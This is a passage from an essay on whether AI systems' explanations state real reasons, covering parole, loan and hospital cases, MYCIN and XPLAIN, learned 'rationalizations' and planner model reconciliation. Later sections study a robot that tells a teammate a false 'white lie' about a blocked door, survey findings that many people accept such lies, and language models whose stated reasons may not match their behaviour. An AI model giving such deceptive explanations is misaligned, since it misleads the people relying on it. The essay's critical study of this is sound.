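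Zerilli claims that something in a machine can play the part that a belief plays in a person, and that people may call it a belief if doing so makes the machine easier to predict. He does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. In a neural network that scores prisoners who are up for parole, for example, the facts fed into it serve as its beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it picked up in training serve as its background beliefs. Suppose the network gives a high score to anyone over 21 whose offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale, and to anyone with a long record or bad behaviour in prison. Someone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with no record and a level-7 offence will get a low score. Zerilli thinks some real systems are nearly as easy to predict. His example is a risk tool used in several US states, which takes in 137 variables.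 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only an offender's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. This does not show that the tool's own scores are easy to predict, because two equally accurate methods can still give many people different scores.

On this view, an explanation is often good enough for assessing a decision if people can understand it and use it to predict what the system will do in other cases. When a town council limits the height of buildings, the public learns more from a sentence about the council's wish to protect local recreation grounds than from brain scans of its members. People can then check the stated reason by using it to make predictions, since a reason that really was operating should lead to the same result in the same circumstances.

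Zerilli also relies on the argument he made with Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan that machines should meet roughly the same standard of explanation as people. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the premise that human and machine decisions are equally opaque. One difference is that stating a reason can affect what a person does next, whereas a sentence that researchers attach to a neural network has no effect on the network. For example, a loan officer who has told one applicant that income decides the matter has some incentive to treat the next applicant the same way.

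In the paper's clearest example, researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies in images, and a post-hoc explanation method revealed that the network was relying on snow in the background. Zerilli restates the finding as an argument: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing more about the network.

He accepts that knowing a system's "belief" is sometimes not enough. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only about this association could not tell whether to act on it.

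Zerilli also accepts explanations that are not faithful to the model. Suppose a model scores prisoners on age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and someone explains a high score by citing race. Zerilli grants that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, because race was never an input, but still considers it valuable if it predicts the scores. It would help a lawyer who suspects discrimination. But it could also lead a prisoner to ask the parole board to delete race from his file, which doesn't contain it.

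Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the worry that nobody may be to blame when a system does wrong. In their example, a company's hiring software ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and gender. If the software runs by itself, no person rejected her. The developers may have been unable to foresee the result, and may even have built the least biased system anyone could. Yet April's position seems different from that of someone harmed by a natural disaster, because people set up and used the software that harmed her, and she can reasonably want one of them to answer for it. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision in many high-stakes cases, except where there is no time to hand over control, as in some road emergencies.

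Putting Herbert, the company's HR manager, in charge of the decision is not enough to make him fully responsible for it. On a standard view, people are directly morally responsible for an act only if they knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault is not directly responsible for the harm. Similarly, Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, if he could not have learned what the ranking rested on. Baum and colleagues conclude that he can be responsible for following the recommendation only if an explanation of it is available to him. They favour an explanation in terms of reasons because he and the system may disagree. He may have information that the system lacked, and he cannot combine it with what the system used unless he knows what that was.

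This is a good argument for giving Herbert an explanation, but it is less clear that the explanation has to cite the system's own reasons. He needs to know what affected the ranking, and he can reason from there himself. If he learns that a gap in April's work history pushed her down the list, he can decide whether a gap is a reason to reject anyone.

### Graff's reply

Graff (2025) replies to both papers in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. He argues that neither of the two main families of views about motivating reasons fits an AI model.

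On causal and dispositional views, an agent's reasons lie in the states that produce its acts or dispose it towards them. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, because the agent takes the consideration to favour the act. The lenient judge treats remorse as a point in favour of leniency. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. In the wolf network, snow makes the output "wolf" more likely, but it is hard to find anything further that would count as accepting snow as evidence.

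On interpretive views, giving someone's reason means showing what they did in a favourable light from their own perspective. Whoever gives the reason should also be able to say why it mattered to that person. Remorse might have mattered to the judge because she hopes offenders will reform, and most people recognise that hope even if they don't share it. But we can say little about why previous arrests matter to the parole network's output, except by describing its training. Graff argues that a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that black-box models do not meet this condition.

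Zerilli partly concedes the point about concerns. He admits that the "desires" of such systems are trivial compared with their beliefs, since a parole network's only goal is to assign risk scores. He thinks this doesn't matter, because knowing the goal still helps people predict the output. But an interpretive view requires the use of arrest records to look sensible from somebody's perspective, and the goal of assigning scores does not make it look sensible from anyone's.

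The disagreement affects what the bank could write to the applicant. Zerilli could allow "the system took your recent move as a sign that you might miss payments", provided that this description predicts how the system treats other people. Baum and colleagues would want something similar on the clerk's screen before he decides. Graff would prefer a causal explanation, such as "your recent move lowered your score more than anything else". He warns that talk of a system's reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on the system too much.

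For letters like this one, Graff's advice is better. Zerilli himself accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs and desires can work just as well if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour. The sentence about the score can meet both conditions, and it avoids suggesting that someone considered what the move meant.

That does not settle what reasons are. Someone who accepts Dennett's view will think Graff asks for more than talk of reasons requires. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine-learning systems are mathematical objects, whose explanations are not causal. This complicates the preference for causal explanations. If he is right, the sentence about the score should not be called a causal explanation, but it still does not attribute a reason to the model.

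### Does the dispute extend to language models?

Zerilli limits his argument to supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples to make a specific kind of prediction. He also assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so a parole network, unlike a parole officer, could not have a secret connection to a prisoner. That assumption is much less safe for a system that writes its own account. Researchers had only the wolf network's behaviour to go on because it never produced statements about itself, whereas a language model can explain its reasons in a way that its behaviour contradicts.

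In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues more broadly that neither today's AI systems nor any foreseeable ones have moral reasons, because they stand outside our "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared human activities in which language has its place. The claim implicitly covers language models, but readers are most likely to resist it there because these models can discuss reasons at length. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current language models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe, where moral competence means the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Even if that is right, a model that can tell good grounds for refusing a loan from bad ones may have refused a particular loan on grounds other than those it gives.

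Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, borrows a different test from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on commitments. People who give a reason have to repair or withdraw it if it conflicts with something else they are committed to. The bank can do this. If it cites the applicant's income and she proves that her income is high, it has to find another ground or reconsider. A chatbot might concede the point in its next message, but it cannot reopen her application unless the bank has given it that authority.

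Philosophers are still arguing about this. Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, was due to speak on "The Reasons of AI Systems" in March 2026 at the Utrecht University workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that a provider may present a language model's stated reasons as the reasons behind a decision without checking them.

### The designers' reasons

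Whether or not the model has reasons, the people who built it certainly did. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, offers a framework that relates explanations to different reasons, values and groups of people. In her example, a hiring algorithm recommends rejecting Nora, a competent candidate, and Nora wants the truth about why, rather than a story that merely hangs together. Kasirzadeh divides the process behind the rejection into five parts, each of which could have produced a different result:

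- The training data, including whose records the designers collected and what they counted as success in the job.
- The learning process, such as whether the system learned from labelled examples.
- The learned function, which turns a CV into a prediction.
- The representation of Nora, meaning the facts about her that the designers chose to measure.
- The features of Nora on which the prediction depended, such as how long she had stayed in earlier jobs.

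Most explanation methods address the learned function or Nora's features. They might show that Aron, whose CV closely resembles hers, had stayed longer in his jobs and was hired. Kasirzadeh argues that explanations should also cover the design, including the mathematics and the quantity the system optimises. Similarly, an insurance customer's premium depends partly on statistical facts about large pools of policyholders, which no list of facts about that customer would reveal.

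Kasirzadeh also argues that nobody can build such a system without making value judgements. An employer that trains a model on managers' past ratings has assumed that those managers valued the right things. Training also requires a loss function, a formula for how bad each mistake is. If the formula treats rejecting a good candidate as no worse than hiring a poor one, the designers have taken a position on who should bear the harm from errors. Nora could read a complete list of her features without learning any of this, because the list explains why she scored lower than Aron, and the designers' choices were the same for both.

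### A hospital that predicts cost

In a hypothetical case, a hospital offers extra care, with home visits and a nurse on call, to the patients who need it most. The hospital has no direct record of need, but it has years of billing records, so the designers train a model to predict how much each patient's treatment will cost next year. This seems reasonable because treating very ill people often costs a lot. The hospital then offers the extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $12,000.

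Two patients have equally severe heart disease. One lives near the hospital, has good insurance and received $18,000 of treatment last year. The model predicts that his treatment will cost $17,000, and the hospital gives him a place. The other lives two hours away and loses a day's pay for every appointment, so she missed most of them last year and her treatment cost only $5,000. The model predicts $6,000 for her, and the hospital turns her down.

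When she asks why, the hospital tells her that her predicted cost was low, mainly because she had few appointments last year. It would be equally faithful to say that she would have got a place with ten more appointments, if the model does respond that way. But she would not learn from either explanation that the designers used cost as a substitute for need because cost was the figure they had. Once she knows this, she can argue that her costs were low because she could not get to the care she needed. In her case, a low figure may be a sign of the need that the programme exists to meet.

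The prediction may well be accurate, since she probably will cost the hospital about $6,000 next year, especially if nobody helps her. An audit comparing predicted costs with actual ones would find nothing wrong, and the hospital would still turn her away if the model were more accurate. The mistake was choosing cost as the thing to predict, so the hospital has to explain and correct that choice.

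The hospital's wording matters too. A doctor who reads "low predicted cost" might object at once, just as anyone can object to the snow. The doctor is much less likely to object if the hospital calls the same number a "risk score".

### Explaining the decision without the model

Buijsman proposes that when an institution uses an opaque system, the people who make the final decision should be able to state the grounds for it without referring to the system. He would allow opaque systems, but wants institutions to avoid those whose output has nearly the same content as the decision. An example is a score that amounts to "refuse", shown to a clerk who has to grant or refuse. Since people often rely on such outputs too much or too little, he would rather institutions use the system for a different task.

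One of his examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests conditions to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it in the usual way. This works well if the patient asks why the doctor thinks she has sepsis, but less well if she asks why nobody tested her for something else, because the system may never have suggested it. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain able to judge which tests a patient needs. If they lose that skill, they can still explain the diagnosis but not the gaps in the evidence for it.

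In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system independently examined the images, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement saved a lot of work and improved the detection of cancer, and doctors who could explain their conclusions made the eventual diagnoses. But when the system flags a woman's images and the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the only reason anyone can give for recalling her is that the system flagged them. Buijsman acknowledges that referral is a high-stakes decision, since false alarms can do serious harm. His proposal works for her diagnosis, but the justification for recalling her depends on the system being reliable.

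He also describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. The rest go to employees, who evaluate them without AI and treat them as complicated cases that need human attention. They pay a sizable portion of these claims. Anyone whose claim is rejected can hear the reasons from the employee who made the decision. A bank could copy this by letting its model approve loans but never refuse them.

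This would be an improvement for the loan applicant, although the employee's reasons do not explain everything. Suppose two people make equally doubtful claims, and the system pays one and sends the other to an employee, who rightly rejects it. If the rejected claimant asks why the other person was paid, the employee cannot answer without talking about the system.

### When a person's grounds are only a cover

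Buijsman's proposal also depends on people stating the grounds they really acted on. Suppose the clerk sees a low score, looks through the applicant's file for something to support it, and writes that her income is modest. That is true, and his written explanation does not rely on the system. But if the score had been high, he would have noticed her steady job in the same file and approved the loan.

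The clerk's stated ground is a cover if a high score would have changed his decision on the same file, but learning that the ground was false would not. If he cites the applicant's income in such a case, he is rationalising the model's output, even if what he writes about her income is true and would be a sensible ground for refusing a loan.

The score can influence him without making his stated reasons a pretext. A low score might prompt him to read the file again and notice an undeclared debt. If he would approve the loan after learning that the debt was somebody else's, the debt is his real reason for refusing. He should also mention that the score led him to find it.

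Nobody can rerun the clerk's decision to check why he made it, and his sincerity is weak evidence that the reasons he gave were the real ones. But the bank can compare groups of clerks. Suppose clerks who see the scores refuse 96 of 100 applicants below the cut-off, while equally experienced colleagues who read the same files without the scores refuse 60. Seeing the scores probably accounts for about 36 of the refusals, whatever grounds the clerks gave in their letters.

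The bank could also make clerks record a provisional decision and their grounds before they see the score, then check how often they change their minds and whether their grounds change too. This would make it harder to invent grounds afterwards, which is also one purpose of legal rules that hold an authority to its original grounds. Baum and colleagues have reason to want such checks, because a clerk who would confirm any score can take the blame for a decision without really having made it.

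### Saying whose reason it is

People who disagree about what a reason is can still accept a practical rule: an explanation should say whose reason each stated reason is. If the facts in the loan case were as follows, the bank could write:

> Our scoring model gave you a score below our cut-off, mainly because you moved recently. The company that built the model included time at an address because, in its records, people who had recently moved missed more payments. Our board refuses loans below the cut-off to limit losses. A member of staff confirmed the refusal but did not assess your application separately.

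The bank describes the model's part as a cause and attributes reasons only to the company and the board. It admits that the clerk had no reasons of his own, which is true but may embarrass the bank. It leaves out the applicant's income because nobody refused her for it.

The applicant can now see where to direct an objection. If she has not moved, the bank's records are wrong. If she moved to look after her father, she can argue that the company's generalisation about people who move is a poor guide to her case. If she thinks the cut-off is too strict, she can take that up with the board. She also knows that nobody has yet considered her circumstances.

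If a language model drafts the letter, the bank should trace every reason to a person or organisation that had it, and delete any it cannot trace. The bank could still attribute a reason falsely, but if the letter says the board set the cut-off to limit losses, an auditor can ask for the minutes of the meeting, whereas "the system considered you a risk" does not identify anyone to ask.

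## Explanations rebuilt for the listener in expert systems and planners

The bank can check a claim about its board's reasons against the minutes of a meeting, and it needs a similar record to check a claim about what its software did. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, already kept such records in the 1970s. Most users could do little with them, so researchers began rewriting the explanations to suit their readers. Anyone can compare a rewritten explanation with the record behind it, which makes these systems useful for studying how far an honest explanation may depart from what happened.

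### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, an early rule-based medical program, advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish the organism's identity, then checked whether their conditions held. If it lacked a fact, it made finding that fact a new goal, and either tried more rules or asked the doctor.

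Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies with the rule it is trying to apply, Rule 037, which in shortened form is:

- **If** the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
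- **then** there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

MYCIN also reports that it has already established the first three conditions. If the doctor types WHY again, she moves one step up the chain and learns that MYCIN needs the organism's family because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. HOW moves her down the chain. If she asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. If she asks how it knows the organism is Gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

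MYCIN could do this because it built a "history tree" during each consultation. Every goal had an entry showing which question MYCIN had asked or which rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and why any had failed. The rules combined about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. The doctor was therefore reading the same rules that produced the advice. When an expert added a rule, nobody had to write an explanation for it.

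The explanations were less closely tied to the rule interpreter, the part of the program that chose which rule to try next. Programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines that answered questions, and Scott and colleagues did not try to make MYCIN read the interpreter's code. If someone had changed the interpreter and forgotten to update those routines, MYCIN could have started misdescribing its own procedure.

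### What the record left out

These explanations were mostly faithful but surprisingly unhelpful for teaching, as Clancey discovered when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this because MYCIN could give the right advice without it. A student who asked why a seven-year-old couldn't have tetracycline would only get the rule back.

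MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for considering one kind of meningitis before another, because there wasn't one. It tried the relevant rules in numerical order, and their numbers followed the order in which people had entered them. The faithful answer was that someone had entered one rule first. Explaining which kind is more urgent would have taught the student more, but it would have been a rationalisation.

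Even an exact copy of a rule could mislead. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition to keep the program from asking about drinking when the patient was a child. A student could easily mistake the condition for medical evidence and conclude that being over 17 made the infection more likely.

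Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It removed conditions such as age and described the rest as steps in an infection. For example, alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and also weakens the patient's defences. This restatement explains the disease better and justifies the rule, but it does not describe how MYCIN used the rule, because MYCIN did not reason about lungs or defences.

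It may not describe how the experts reasoned either. Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or justified them slowly and tentatively. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help people interpret why someone wrote a rule, but do not prove it correct.

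### Storing the designer's rationale

A rationale can be saved while the system is being built, rather than worked out afterwards. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an ordinary expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake turns out fine, but the cook can't explain why the recipe works, and whoever wrote it may have known but didn't record the reason.

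Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud, and Swartout answered them himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was going to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could describe its own steps in English, but it had no access to the medical knowledge behind them.

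XPLAIN, his solution, was a system that wrote the advisory program automatically and kept a record of how it did so. It started with two bodies of knowledge:

- A domain model, which contained facts. For example, digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm, and so does a low level of potassium in the blood.
- A set of domain principles, which contained methods, such as checking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug and lowering the dose if it is present.

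XPLAIN combined the principle with the fact to produce a step that checks potassium and adjusts the dose. It stored this derivation, so it could later show a doctor why potassium mattered. The justification was also faithful to the design process, because it gave the actual reason the step was included in the program. Clancey's restatements lacked this advantage because he wrote them for rules that already existed.

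The hospital that used cost as a substitute for need could have kept a similar record of why its designers chose cost. The patient could then have objected to those reasons, though recording them wouldn't have made the choice a good one.

XPLAIN still could not explain why an expert accepted the facts and principles. It also required people to write them down, which is possible for a program that advises on digitalis but much harder for one that learns from millions of examples.

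### A second process writes the explanation

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, list four purposes of explanation: finding errors while building the system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them. An engineer looking for errors needs to see the flaws in the reasoning, but an account that leaves them out may be better at persuading a doctor, even when the advice is wrong.

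Their own prototype changed the explanation in a fairly safe way. Each concept in a chain of causes had a complexity score, and users rated their expertise from 1 to 10. By default, the program mentioned only concepts with scores between the user's rating and two points above it, and linked those directly. Someone who gave herself a 3 and asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told only that it raises the level of calcium in the blood, which causes stones. This short answer was true, and if she asked for more detail, the program added that the gland's activity breaks down bone and that the extra calcium ends up in the urine.

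Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of the program's steps, which were much more useful to the engineers who maintained a system than to its users. In their view, an effective explanation often had to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that the system had not used. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, handled by a second process. After the expert system reaches its conclusion, this process constructs a line of reasoning from the data to that conclusion.

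Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the system's route the "line of reasoning" and the route the second process builds the "line of explanation". The second process looks for "plausible connections" between parts of the line of reasoning. If the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the second process can present a simpler one. Wick points out that human experts do something similar when they can't remember every step of their thinking and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may partly explain how good human explanations are. It may also explain some of the mistakes people make about their own reasons.

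Suppose, for example, that a program diagnoses faults in heating systems. It has a list of twelve possible faults, rules out eleven, and concludes that the pump has failed. A second process then writes:

> The pump has failed, so hot water is not circulating. The boiler therefore overheated, and its safety switch turned it off.

The homeowner can follow this, and it may be entirely true, but the program never worked out what a failed pump would do. It reached its conclusion by ruling out the other faults on its list. If the real fault is a stuck valve and the list omits it, the homeowner can't guess that from the explanation. An engineer who read the original record would at least see which faults the program had considered.

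The homeowner still needn't read the record. The second process could keep its account of the pump and add, "The program reached this diagnosis by ruling out eleven other faults." She would then know how the program made the diagnosis and where it might be wrong.

### Learning what a person would have said

The second process in Wick and Thompson's approach at least starts from the system's own reasoning. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues dropped this requirement in *Rationalization: A Neural Machine Translation Approach to Generating Natural Language Explanations* (2018), which defined "AI rationalization" as explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way.

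The researchers used Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. People thought aloud while playing it, and the researchers matched what they said with the state of the game and the move they made. They then trained a neural network, of the kind used to translate between languages, to turn states and moves into sentences. When a separate program played the game, the network could describe that program's moves in the way a human player might, for example as waiting for a gap in the traffic.

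In their evaluation, people found these explanations more satisfying than alternatives such as a bare statement of each move or the numbers behind the program's choice. This is unsurprising, since a bare statement doesn't explain anything and most people can't interpret the numbers. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that they had given up some accuracy to make the explanations quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand.

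The network's input was the state of the game and the move, so two programs that made the same move in the same state would get the same explanation, even if one was avoiding a truck and the other had picked a direction at random. An explanation might happen to fit the program's calculation, but the method provides no way to check. High ratings don't show that it fits, because the raters couldn't check either.

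Calling the method "rationalization" was at least honest towards other researchers. A spectator of the game probably needs to know only what a human player might have been thinking, but someone deciding whether to let the same program drive a car needs to know more, because she would take the sentence about the gap in traffic as evidence that the program responds to gaps.

### Explaining a plan to someone with an old map

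So far the second process has adapted an explanation to the listener's expertise or to what sounds natural. Swartout's trials showed a need to adapt it also to differences between the user's understanding and the system's. One student was confused when the program asked whether renal function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were abnormal but not getting worse. Swartout noted that dealing with this would require a model of those differences, which XPLAIN did not include.

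Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, did attempt something like it for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They criticise earlier explanations as "soliloquy", because the system explained its plan using only its own model of the task. If the listener has a different model, even a perfect account of the system's reasoning may leave her puzzled.

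In their approach, the robot's model $M^R$ and the human's model $M^H$ both specify the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of each action. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ under model $M$, and let $C^*_M$ be the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The robot chooses a plan that is cheapest under its own model. The plan needs explaining if the human's model makes some other plan look cheaper:

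$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

An explanation is a set of changes to the human's model. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal under the changed model. To find the shortest complete explanation, the algorithm searches through possible models, starting from the human's and changing one fact at a time. Listing every difference between the human's model and the robot's would also be a complete explanation, but it could be very long.

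The method is honest because every change in this search has to agree with the robot's own model. The robot can leave out differences, but it can't tell the human anything that is false in its own model.

### The blocked corridors

Suppose a robot and a human are searching a building after an earthquake, and the human's map was made before the earthquake. On her map, a door on the left opens onto three corridors, which lead to a storeroom in 4, 5 and 6 minutes. A route round the right-hand side takes 10 minutes. The door is clear, but rubble blocks all three corridors further along. The robot takes the 10-minute route, and she asks why.

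| What the robot tells her | Fastest route on her updated map | Does the robot's route now look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 minutes | No |
| Rubble blocks the first corridor | 5 minutes | No |
| Rubble blocks the first and second corridors | 6 minutes | No |
| Rubble blocks all three corridors | 10 minutes | Yes |
| The door on the left is blocked | 10 minutes | Yes |

With the constraint, the shortest complete explanation needs three changes. Without it, one is enough, because a blocked door would cut off all three corridors at once. The robot would then tell her that the door is blocked, although the door is not blocked in its own model.

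The robot can produce this lie without bad intentions. If it searches only for the shortest explanation that will satisfy her, it will choose one statement over three. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, acknowledge that removing the constraint from their method allows this kind of white lie, and point out that engineers could build such behaviour deliberately.

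The lie could also do harm later. It was good enough to explain one plan, but it stays on the teammate's map and affects the next one. Suppose someone is trapped in a small office just inside the door. A teammate who thinks the door is blocked won't try to reach the office, though she could if she knew about the rubble.

Even with the constraint, a short explanation can cause confusion. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. Its human partner doesn't know this and wonders why it tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The shortest complete explanation is that the robot has to tuck its arm before moving.

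If she later learns that the robot also has to crouch, the plan will look wrong again, since she doesn't know that tucking the arm makes it crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it in this way. The robot could make its explanation monotonic by adding that tucking the arm also lowers its body. This takes her a little more time but prevents a later surprise.

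The constraint makes an explanation honest relative to the robot's model, which may be wrong. If someone has cleared the first corridor since the robot last saw it, the robot's statement about rubble is a mistake rather than a lie. The method also assumes that the robot knows what is in the human's model and that the human can plan as well as the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that in practice a robot would have to learn the human's model.

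These explanations also don't describe how the planner found its plan. The robot may have considered thousands of routes in a strange order, but it can show its teammate why its route is the best one without mentioning the search. Model reconciliation therefore justifies the plan with facts that the robot's model contains. A teammate usually wants this justification, though an engineer investigating a slow planner would want the search record.

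### What people think of white lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about a similar search-and-rescue scenario. One group of 49 imagined working with a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot working with a human, and a third group of 48 imagined working with a robot teammate. All participants rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

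In the white-lie case, the explainer was taking a long route because of rubble in several places. A full explanation would have to mention all the rubble, but a false claim that a door was blocked would satisfy the teammate immediately. Participants tended to find the lie acceptable. Support was highest in the third group, where about 60% were positive about giving the false explanation to a robot.

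The researchers then asked whether the lie would still be acceptable if the teammate was likely to discover it from a replay. The majority in favor disappeared in both groups with a human listener but remained where the listener was a robot, so participants apparently did not mind much if a robot found out they had lied to it.

A third question was about an accurate but more abstract explanation, which was that the left and right parts of the building were not connected on the upper part of the map. The explainer had not used this fact while planning, but only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and about 20 points higher when a robot received it.

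People were more divided over another kind of falsehood, in which the explainer steers a teammate away from an area by saying it is clear when it isn't. Across all the scenarios, opinions clustered at agreement and disagreement, with little consensus.

The study is useful mainly for the contrast between the false explanation and the abstract one. It has several limits:

- Nobody was in the position of a human who had been lied to. Participants were either the ones misleading a teammate or observers of a robot doing it.
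- The statements told participants that the lie achieved its purpose more effectively, and the scenario did not include any harm from it.
- The same people answered the questions in sequence, so the abstract explanation may have looked better because it came after a lie.
- Each group had only about 50 people, who were imagining a rescue rather than taking part in one.

Later work suggests that the purpose of a lie matters to people. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Andres Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three scenarios about deceptive robots. Participants were most accepting of a care robot that spared a woman with Alzheimer's disease the news that her husband was dead, and least accepting of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people. Neither robot was explaining its own decision, so the study does not settle whether people would accept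 false explanations. Even if a large majority did, a false explanation could still wrong the person who receives it.

### When may an explanation depart from the record?

Omitting or reordering steps is the easiest departure to defend. The short account of kidney stones omits several steps, but the reader can ask for them, and they would probably not change what she does. The account of the failed pump needs more care because it replaces elimination with a causal story. Unless the explanation also mentions the elimination, the homeowner may trust the diagnosis for the wrong reason.

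True statements that the system did not use are harder to judge. The robot's abstract explanation and the bank's letter about income can both be true, though neither describes a step in the original process. The robot's explanation is fair because it summarises the facts about rubble that led to the plan, and the robot would have taken a different route if the two sides of the building had been connected. The letter is a rationalisation, since the bank refused the applicant because of her recent move and would have done so even if her income had been higher.

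If researchers discovered that tetracycline did not harm teeth after all, MYCIN would keep advising against it until someone changed the rule. An explanation should therefore not present tooth damage as something MYCIN took into account, but it can present it as the medical experts' reason for the rule, if that was their reason.

False but helpful statements require listeners to limit how they use them. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this explanation but that it still works as a memory aid. A teacher can use it honestly by telling students that it is only a memory aid, just as a physics teacher can tell them that no real surface is frictionless. The robot's teammate can't limit how she uses the claim about the door,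 because she doesn't know it is false.

The true statement "you can't get through on the left" is about as short as the white lie "the door on the left is blocked", which weakens the usual excuse that there isn't time to tell the truth. The search produced the lie because it could only change facts about particular doors and corridors. If the robot could express more general facts, it would have much less reason to lie.

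A reasonable test is to imagine that the listener later sees the full record. If she would find that the explanation gave her a false belief about something she relied on it for, the departure from the record was not permissible. Someone who asked about kidney stones out of curiosity would have no complaint about the missing steps, but the trapped person's rescuer would have a serious complaint about the door. An auditor relies on explanations to find errors, so even a reordering that looks harmless could mislead her, and she should have the record as well.

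One weakness of the test is that the provider has to guess what the listener will rely on. A robot and its teammate share the goal of finding survivors, so the robot has no reason to guess badly. A bank might find it convenient to assume that an applicant only wants to know what to do next time, when she wants to know whether it treated her fairly. Where interests conflict like this, someone other than the provider should also be able to compare the explanation with the record.

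### Caveats and silence

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that developers and regulators should hold AI systems to a high standard of avoiding falsehoods. A system can meet this standard without giving a full answer if it adds a caveat or declines to comment. In the cases above, the robot could say "this is a simplified account" or "I can't explain the route briefly, but the left side is impassable". If the heating program can establish only that the pump failed, it could decline to say why.

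A caveat works best when it is specific. A homeowner who reads "The program reached this diagnosis by ruling out other faults" knows what to question. "This explanation may be simplified" is too general to help her do that, and if the bank puts it in every letter, customers will soon stop reading it. Declining to comment avoids a lie, but if the bank owes an applicant an explanation, she still doesn't have one.

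A rule against false statements would also allow the bank's letter about income, which may be true. Someone can discover that the letter is unfaithful only by comparing it with what produced the score. For a MYCIN explanation, they could check the history tree. The network that writes the Frogger explanations never receives the reason for a move, so adding a caveat or withholding the explanation would not recover it.

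## After-the-fact explanations of statistical models

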